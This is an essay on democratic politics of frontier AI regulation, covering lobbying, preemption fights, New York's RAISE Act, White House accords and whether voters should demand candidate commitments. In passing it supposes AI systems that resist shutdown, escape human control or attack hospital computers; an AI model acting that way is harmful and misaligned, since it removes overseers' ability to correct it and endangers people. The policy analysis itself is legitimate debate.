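ControlAI, which recruits British parliamentarians to support binding AI rules, relies mostly on direct contact. Leticia García Martínez, a member of its staff, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that very few of the lawmakers were up to date on the subject. The Michigan and New Mexico experiments suggest that contact should work best with such lawmakers, because a legislator without a settled view has little to give up. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign.

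The lawmakers' support doesn't show how many of them ControlAI persuaded. The lawmakers it briefed weren't a random sample, and those who agreed to a meeting may have been more worried about AI to begin with. The Lords debates and the Commons amendment that followed are better evidence, since parliamentarians had to spend their own time on them.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won a majority large enough to pass such a law but had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Ministers probably delayed partly because they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration. Constituents can add pressure by asking their MPs about the promise, but probably few voters chose Labour because of it.

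### Rules that few people follow

Companies have a large advantage over the public when few voters are paying attention. Culpepper (2010) concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." His main example was corporate takeover law, which few voters follow. Ministers who write such rules rely on experts, many of whom work for the affected companies, and face no consequences for accepting their advice. If voters start to care, politicians also have to worry about losing their seats.

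If Culpepper is right, frontier AI companies will probably get most of what they want, because few people base their vote on AI. The companies probably have the most influence over details, such as which tests count or how soon a company must report an incident. A voter may want models tested but have no opinion on whether a company should get three days or thirty to report a failure.

This advantage shrinks when companies disagree. Culpepper (2021) described in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* how governments can play divided companies off against one another. United companies can still lose, as Swiss business groups did in public votes on immigration and executive pay. But those groups were also united against an inheritance tax, and they helped turn voters against it by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized companies. AI companies were divided over regulation in 2026,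 which gave legislators a choice of corporate allies. If the companies agreed that a testing law would destroy jobs, the law might quickly lose support.

A scandal can draw attention to a subject people had ignored. In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals turn latent opinion into outrage and briefly make it embarrassing for politicians to block new laws. They first noticed this when studying the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 crash. According to a review in Prospect, the crash alone had not been enough to produce strong regulation. The AI incidents of 2026 may have put similar pressure on Congress, but the Senate's safety talks had stalled by the end of September.

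### Whose opinions count

Even if politicians respond to opinion, they may respond mainly to the opinions of richer people. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy proposals that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the results with the views of people at the middle of the income scale, people richer than 90% of Americans, and interest groups. In their model, the preferences of the affluent had an estimated effect of 0.76, compared with 0.03 for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

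Average and affluent Americans want the same thing on most policies, so it is hard to tell whose opinion affected the outcome. Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which average citizens had substantial influence, and more than 20% of the simulations still produced an estimate of that influence near zero. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the datasets he generated and had accidentally weakened the influence he built into them. Without those problems, fewer than 1% of the simulations produced an estimate near zero. This seems to answer Bashir well, but it does not answer later critics.

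In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found only 185 proposals on which the middle class and the affluent disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53% of them, which is much closer to an even split than one would expect if politicians ignored the middle class.

The newest criticism concerns another of Gilens's methods, used before his work with Page. To separate the groups' influence, he looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can hide a real effect of poorer people's opinions. An example with invented numbers shows how:

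| Policies | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Those the rich like more than the poor do | 30% | 40% |
| | 50% | 50% |
| Those the poor like more than the rich do | 50% | 30% |
| | 70% | 40% |

In both halves of the table, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But if each row has the same number of policies and a researcher combines the two halves, the chance of adoption is 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favor. Their opinions would seem to have no effect, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

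Enns also found that Gilens and Page's other method depends heavily on how it corrects for errors in the polls. He does not conclude that politicians respond equally to rich and poor, because the groups' views overlap too much for these data to show it. When he compared the whole public with interest groups, both predicted policy. The estimates were 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

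None of this shows how much influence billionaires have. The "affluent" in these data were families earning about $155,000 a year in 2022 dollars, which two schoolteachers in California could earn together. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, Gelman (2026) told Enns that political influence surely rises a great deal between the 90th and the 100th percentile, and Enns agreed. For frontier AI, the influence of the donors and companies at the very top matters most, and the surveys didn't reach enough of them to measure it.

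### The failure of preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Few people knew the ban was in the bill, so the public had almost no chance to object before the vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later admitted that she hadn't known about the ban and said she would have voted no if she had. This is the method Arnold described, but here it also hid the measure from some of the members who voted for it.

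Once the ban was public, opponents organized against it, including 40 state attorneys general, Republican governors, children's groups and conservatives who distrusted large technology companies. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Not all 99 of those senators opposed it. Ted Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed and it was clear that he would lose.

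In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) cite a survey from that May in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. They describe Congress as "essentially unanimous" against the ban, but the House had passed it weeks earlier.

Public opinion probably helped the ban's opponents, since no senator had to fear losing votes for removing it. But almost nobody considered AI the most important issue in 2025, so fear of losing votes over it can't explain much of the result by itself. State officials also wanted to keep their powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, and they would have wanted these things even if most voters had never heard of preemption.

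Republican leaders tried again that fall with the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but that attempt also failed. In December, Trump signed an order that Toscano and Stone describe as a response to the two defeats. It told his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, and it told the administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money from them.

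Trump's executive order went against what most voters wanted, but he can't run for president again, and members of Congress didn't have to cast a vote that opponents could use against them. Industry lobbying explains the order much better than public opinion does. But Sanders and Schneier overstate its effect when they write that it "neutered" the states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California enacted two more AI safety laws in 2026.

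The later bills made concessions to opponents. The House draft of 2026 shortened the override of state laws to three years, and the Senate draft paired its override with a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. These concessions suggest that, after the defeats of 2025, the industry had to give up more to get preemption. Public opinion contributed to that, mainly because organized opponents could cite it.

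### New York's RAISE Act

When Congress does nothing, advocates can turn to the states, where a few determined legislators can achieve more. A law in a large state can also affect the whole country, because frontier AI companies are unlikely to give up that state's customers. The companies then have a reason to ask Congress for one national standard.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

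Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes. The final version kept the safety plans and the 72-hour deadline but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Public opinion may have discouraged Hochul from vetoing the act. She was about to run for reelection, and Trump had signed his order against state AI laws about a week earlier, so signing the act let her show Democratic voters that she would resist him. But public opinion doesn't explain why she weakened the act. Companies had an obvious reason to want smaller fines, while voters who like AI regulation had none.

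California's example was probably important too. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, in September. Hochul's changes brought New York's act closer to SB 53, so the companies had less new work to do. Leading the Future, the industry network that later spent millions against Bores, supported the version she signed.

The history of the act fits Culpepper's claim fairly well. Hochul signed an AI safety law, a decision the public could see. The industry did better on the changes to the law's release rule and penalties, which few people were watching.

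### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

Trump's tone on AI changed quickly in the fall of 2026. On September 14 he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In the accord, "Super Intelligence" means AI of every kind. The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the phrase, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

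On October 4, Trump announced a task force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Around the election, he said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

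His policy changed less than his tone. The White House had already shown companies an outline of a voluntary safety framework in August, before the "hoax" remark, so the accord continued an existing approach with more ceremony. LaCasse reported that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework's details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

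The summer's incidents alone can't explain the change in tone, because Trump called the danger a hoax about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But they may have made later warnings more believable. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, and colleagues at several companies supported him. Common Dreams reported that one of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

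The evidence about what started the work is more direct for Congress. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the Senate negotiations said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. They may have named the most dramatic cause, and Coxon's warning might have had little effect in a year without incidents. Still, they pointed to an insider's warning rather than to polls.

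The companies were lobbying at the same time. On September 9, OpenAI's Chris Lehane published a plan to seek mandatory national safety requirements, support some state laws, agree on standards with competitors and build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI also emailed congressional offices asking for a law. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump could therefore announce an accord without angering the largest companies.

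Polls gave Trump a reason to sound more concerned about AI, because most Americans thought it was developing too fast and an election was five weeks away. On December 3, a month after the election, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). That he kept the accord after the election suggests votes were not his only motive. He may also have kept it because it helps him resist stricter laws.

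Public worry probably influenced how Trump talked about AI, but the companies' preferences better explain what he did. Large majorities wanted guardrails, and many voters wanted binding ones, but they got commitments that a company can abandon without breaking the law. The accord could also reassure voters enough to reduce the demand for a law.

### The Sanders-Casar bill and its rivals

The strictest proposal in Congress was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that could surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, as well as systems with certain traits that might lead to them. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules.

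Common Dreams reported that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and a smaller majority of Republicans supported the plan. If Congress followed the polls, the bill would have a serious chance of passing. But it had not become law by early December, and it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Casar has since turned to a narrower proposal. In November he said a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a bill could attract members who reject a general pause. It would also be easier for voters to follow, if its drafters can define how much of the work AI may do before the ban applies.

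Amodei made a competing proposal that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

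Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Few voters would have read the draft, but the advocates who did got Anthropic to promise a change before any member of Congress had to vote on it.

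## Whether voters should demand commitments

Voters have good reason to ask candidates what they think about frontier AI and whether they would require outside testing. They have less reason to make candidates promise a particular outcome, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence, because such a promise depends more on facts nobody knows yet and leaves less room for compromise.

### Views, procedures and outcomes

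A voter at a town hall could ask a Senate candidate to state and explain a view on whether companies should be free to release frontier models without outside testing. She could also ask the candidate to commit to a procedure, such as mandatory outside testing, or to an outcome, such as a ban on superintelligence whatever the tests find.

All three demands came up in 2026. The Center for Humane Technology's guide suggests questions that draw out a candidate's views. Public First Action told Axios it wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic, which would require only that candidates state their views. Mallory McMorrow promised a procedure, which she told Transformer resembled the rigorous safety testing and recalls of Michigan's car industry. Bernie Sanders wanted other politicians to support an outcome.

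### The case for demanding commitments

Sanders and Schneier call AI a political issue that voters must "demand accountability on". A fuller argument for demanding commitments has four premises:

1. Decisions about frontier AI affect everyone.
2. Some of these decisions are hard to reverse.
3. Companies and officials will otherwise make them without the public's consent.
4. A public promise is the cheapest check voters have.

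The first premise, that advanced AI affects nearly everyone, is true but only weakly supports demanding commitments. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers can harm patients who have never used AI. But interest rates also affect nearly everyone, and few voters ask candidates to promise a particular rate. People affected by a decision have a claim to some say in it, but not necessarily to a promise made years ahead.

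Some decisions about AI are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. A pause can also do permanent harm, because people may die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped find. But Congress can lift a pause, whereas nobody may be able to recall a model that has escaped human control. This difference is a good reason to wait until someone has tested a model, but not by itself a reason never to build one.

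The third premise is truer of companies than of officials. The public doesn't elect OpenAI's board, but it elects members of Congress, who have the authority to vote on AI even if they campaigned on grocery prices. "Consent" is also too strong a word, since someone who voted for the losing candidate hasn't agreed to what the winner does. Voters can more reasonably expect a chance to influence the decision and to remove whoever makes it.

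Companies have more chances to influence officials between elections. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society groups. More meetings don't prove more influence, but officials who mostly meet companies probably hear more about what a rule would cost than about why the public wants it.

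Voters can easily ask for a promise, but they then have to check whether the politician keeps it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that choosing a representative who already shares your aims is often more efficient than monitoring one who doesn't. Voters may have to watch a reluctant senator for six years after she promises to support AI testing, but a candidate who can explain why she distrusts companies' own tests probably needs less monitoring. Voters should therefore ask for reasons as well as promises.

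### Burke and the judgment of representatives

In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke, just elected to the British Parliament, objected to the idea that voters could instruct their representatives how to vote. He said a representative owes voters his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He saw no sense in a system "in which the determination precedes the discussion".

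Burke's objection applies well to AI. A senator who has ruled out a pause, or promised a ban, may later see test results that convince her she was wrong. She then has to break her promise or vote for what she now considers a bad policy.

But Burke was attacking binding instructions. He also wanted "the most unreserved communication" between representatives and voters, so a candidate who refuses to say what she thinks about AI can't cite him in her defense. Promising outside testing fits his argument better than promising a ban, because testers produce evidence before anyone decides whether to release a model.

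Burke's independence made his voters in Bristol so unhappy that by 1780 he couldn't win there again, and he accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Modern politicians may also depend on patrons. Representative Val Hoyle filled out a questionnaire from the industry group Build American AI before its allies endorsed her. Candidates may still have to satisfy donors even if voters ask them for no commitments.

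Mansbridge offers another reason not to treat promises as the only standard. She distinguishes promissory representation, in which politicians keep the promises they made at the last election, from anticipatory representation, in which they do what they expect voters to approve of at the next one. She considers both legitimate. If a House member promises light regulation in 2026 and an accident turns her voters against it in 2027, she may represent them better by changing her position than by keeping her promise.

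Anticipation is less useful for preventing disasters, because politicians have little reason to expect a reward for prevention.

Some promises also go out of date faster than others. A promise to ban superintelligence may define it by the wrong abilities, while a promise to require testing can still apply if the tests change. Candidates can revise a stated view most easily. They could do so through what Mansbridge calls "deliberative accountability", in which representatives and voters keep questioning each other about whether they still agree and why.

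### Whether voters know enough

The philosopher Jason Brennan would give many voters less power by requiring people to show some competence before they can vote. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he compares these voters to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. He argues that the defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict, even if it is correct, because people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high and the government imposes the result by force.

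Brennan's argument and the case for demanding commitments both start from a concern with high-stakes decisions that people can't escape. But his principle also applies to politicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws without knowing it was in the bill. Politicians who are left alone won't necessarily use good judgment, and voters don't need to understand AI to ask whether a politician has read a bill.

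It is also hard to decide who would count as competent. *Against Epistocracy* (2019) objects that people who know more about politics also tend to be more dogmatic, and that social scientists often disagree with one another. AI researchers disagree about extinction risk too, so a test of technical knowledge wouldn't identify who is right.

Achen and Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* that even well-informed voters mostly choose candidates by social identity and party loyalty. If so, a promise about AI may have little effect on the vote even when everyone understands it. This is a reason not to expect much from promises, but it doesn't show that voters are wrong to ask for them.

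The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks voters can do their job without mastering the details. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), he notes that 30% to 60% of people get basic political questions wrong in surveys. But people also know little about the machines they use or the tax laws they follow, and still manage fairly well by relying on mechanics, accountants and friends. On his view, citizens should choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while legislators and experts work out how to achieve those aims.

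Brennan had already criticized this division of labor in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He argued that voters often can't tell whether politicians have served their aims, whereas a yacht owner can let the captain steer because the owner can see whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti. If voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles, the party may have failed, or it may have prevented something worse.

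AI makes this harder, because voters can't see a catastrophe that a party prevented. Voters may also need facts to choose their aims. A voter might accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research but reject a one-in-ten chance, and experts disagree about which estimate is closer to the truth.

Christiano accepts that, besides choosing aims, citizens need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing them. He thinks they can get this confidence from shortcuts, such as trusting people who know more, and he criticizes Achen and Bartels for dismissing shortcuts instead of asking when they work. Pevnick, in *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*, describes an arrangement that might help, in which a few legislators learn enough about a subject to question the experts, other members of their party defer to them, and voters hold the party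 to account.

Voters could use a published report by independent testers as a shortcut on AI. An AI super PAC's ad calling a candidate a "MAGA warrior" is a bad shortcut. Mandatory testing would partly answer Brennan by giving voters evidence they now lack, though they would still need experts to judge the tests.

Bagg argues in *The Power of the Multitude* that even if voters are as ignorant as Brennan says, elections are valuable because they keep incumbents and other elites from entrenching their power. A voter who can't design a safety test can still object to a company grading its own safety tests. But Bagg also thinks the state needs substantial discretionary power, so this defense does not clearly support pledges that settle every decision in advance.

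### Party conflict

Making AI an election issue could lose a safety law the votes it needs. To override a veto by Trump in the new Congress, Democrats would need the votes of 11 more senators and up to 32 more House members. Those votes would be hard to get if testing became a Democratic cause. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (February 2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were already putting AI regulation at the center of their campaigns.

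Opinion can split by party quickly. Republicans had supported free trade for years but turned against it during the 2016 campaign as Trump attacked trade agreements, according to a 2020 article on a London School of Economics blog. In *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas warn that sorting people into opposing camps makes destructive conflict more likely. They cite climate change and COVID-19 as issues where division weakened the response. Sorting people this way also leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on something. A Republican senator who supports AI testing helps that cause more than another Democrat would, partly because the senator is a surprising validator.

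But the Republican shift on trade didn't start with voters asking candidates for promises, and Trump could likewise turn AI testing into a party issue even if voters asked for nothing. Asking candidates of both parties early might make that harder, since a Republican who had publicly promised testing would be hurt politically by following Trump in opposing it. No experiment has tested whether early requests have this effect for AI, and a demand made mostly by Democratic groups could easily make testing more partisan.

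The strongest opposition to public campaigning comes from within AI policy. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the writer Anton Leicht warned advocates that they were "summoning spirits" they couldn't control. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once the public cares strongly about an AI issue, policy depends more on the economy and other grievances than on whether it would work. A broad coalition can block a bad bill because its members only need to agree that they dislike it. The groups that defeated the ban on state AI laws had much more trouble agreeing on what Congress should do instead.

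Leicht would therefore keep rules for frontier AI out of public view while experts, companies and politicians work out a compromise. Leicht admits to being troubled by the democratic objection, but answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let the public judge their record later. That is reasonable when the public can correct the mistakes, but judgment comes too late if the compromise allows a company to release something nobody can recall. The people most worried about irreversible harm therefore have the most reason to reject this answer.

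Other advocates think they can't win without the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that politicians respond to what they think constituents want, and that worries about jobs and fairness can lead people to care about catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which uses surveys from five countries, similarly argues that campaigning on everyday harms can create demand for broader rules.

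Some evidence suggests that extinction risk alone is a poor way to mobilize people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. The largest protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026.

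A broader campaign can also lose supporters. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* advises advocates to take political positions only when their central aims require it, because every other position makes them less credible to people who disagree with it. By this standard, the AI Pact should have asked only for mandatory safety reviews. Its dividend for workers may attract labor unions, but it also gives a Republican who supports safety reviews a reason not to sign.

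Industry groups are also bringing AI into elections. Leading the Future wants candidates to support a single national framework. Companies would find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty, and a model released in one state can do harm in another. But a candidate who agrees that the rules should be national still hasn't said how strict they should be.

Pledges about outcomes can make agreement impossible even when everyone shares an aim. Suppose 34 senators promise to reject any bill that overrides state AI laws and 34 others promise to reject any bill that doesn't. Neither kind of bill could get the 67 votes needed to override a veto, even if all 100 senators wanted frontier models tested. If the senators had promised only to support testing, they could still bargain over the role of the states.

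### Other things voters care about

A voter who insists on a promise about AI may have to accept a candidate she disagrees with on everything else. Suppose the only candidate who supports testing AI systems also wants to cut her health insurance. To vote for that candidate, she would have to believe that the position on AI mattered more, given how likely Congress is to vote on each issue.

But she can ask for a commitment without making it her only test. She can learn both candidates' positions on AI and still decide that health insurance matters more. Adding one question to a 34-question survey also takes little attention away from the others.

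The problem is worse when organized groups each demand promises on their own issue. In a close primary, a few hundred committed voters could get a candidate to promise something most of her constituents would reject if they knew about it. A group that wants to avoid this can publish its questions and the candidates' answers so other voters can object before the election.

Outcome pledges are the most likely to cause such conflicts because they can rule out other things the voter values. A permanent halt to advanced AI might prevent a disaster but also delay medical treatments. A promise to test each model before release postpones that trade-off until there is more evidence about the particular model, though testing also takes time and money.

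### People who can't vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but their government has legal authority over several of the leading AI companies. If everyone affected by a decision deserves a say in it, an American election leaves out most of the people affected, including everyone not yet born.

American voters can also ask for promises that make people in other countries worse off. A candidate might promise to test whether models can help attack American hospitals but allow companies to sell the same models for use against hospitals abroad. Burke faced a smaller version of this problem when he told the voters of Bristol that he was a member of Parliament for the whole nation and would oppose a local interest that conflicted with the general good. His argument concerned only the good of the nation, so it doesn't address harm to people in other countries.

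Mansbridge calls it surrogate representation when legislators speak for people outside their districts. Legislators sometimes feel responsible to these people, who cannot vote them out. A senator could act for foreigners or future generations in the same way, but only if she or her own voters care about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Wendy Salkin's work on informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group that never chose them. An AI safety group that claims to speak for future generations could gain this status, but future people can't correct it if it misunderstands them. Advocates on both sides can also claim to speak for future people, and one group might say they need protection from extinction while another says they need the wealth AI could create.

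This objection is a reason to ask candidates whom their policy would protect, but not a reason to keep quiet, since foreigners and future people have no vote either way. Preventing human extinction would serve nearly everyone, including people who can't vote. A long pause is harder to judge, since someone seriously ill today may lose from a delay that makes later generations safer. Foreign voters can also pressure their own governments, as campaigners in Britain and Canada have tried to do, though those governments can't write American law.

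### Assemblies, agencies and ballot measures

Other ways of making decisions about frontier AI avoid some of these problems but have their own:

| Method | Who has a say | Time to study AI | Changing course as AI changes | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's promise | Voters in one race | Usually little | Depends on the wording | Voters at the next election |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of the public | Days or weeks | Requires another meeting | The legislature, if the assembly only advises |
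| Expert agency | The public only indirectly | Years | Can revise its tests | Congress, the president or the courts |
| Ballot measure | All voters in the town or state | Usually little | Often requires another vote | Voters, or lawmakers where the rules allow it |

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it before making a recommendation. They have more time to learn about AI than most voters do, and they don't need campaign money. Random selection also makes the group fairly representative. If 60% of the public would support testing after hearing the evidence, a random group of 100 would have a majority in favor about 97% of the time, assuming the people who accept the invitation are no different from those who decline.

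People who didn't take part may see no reason to obey the assembly. Mansbridge thinks representatives chosen by lot can be legitimate, but Sutherland explains in *The Triumph of Election* that the political theorist Bernard Manin disagrees. An assembly that only advises avoids much of this dispute, but Congress can ignore its advice. An international assembly could include foreigners, which no American election does, but no country would have to follow its recommendations.

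An expert agency can respond to new models much faster than an assembly or Congress can. But companies would have their usual advantage over the public in the agency's technical decisions, which few voters follow. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, notes that the ideals of careful deliberation and democratic control often conflict. An agency that ignores public opinion may reason better about test results, but it has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the agency to decide whether a model meets it.

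Ballot measures give voters the most direct control, but they work less well for frontier AI than for data centers. A measure that sets a fixed technical threshold can become outdated, and Brennan's worry about ignorant voters applies to it more strongly than to a choice between candidates. A measure that requires independent testing and lets the testers update the details would be safer.

Most of these alternatives also depend on elected politicians. Congress would have to create a national testing agency, fund it and decide whether it could block a release. A national citizens' assembly would need a similar law before anyone had to act on its recommendations. Voters who would rather leave frontier AI to experts or to a random group of citizens can still ask candidates to vote to set up the body and make it independent enough that the companies can't choose its members.
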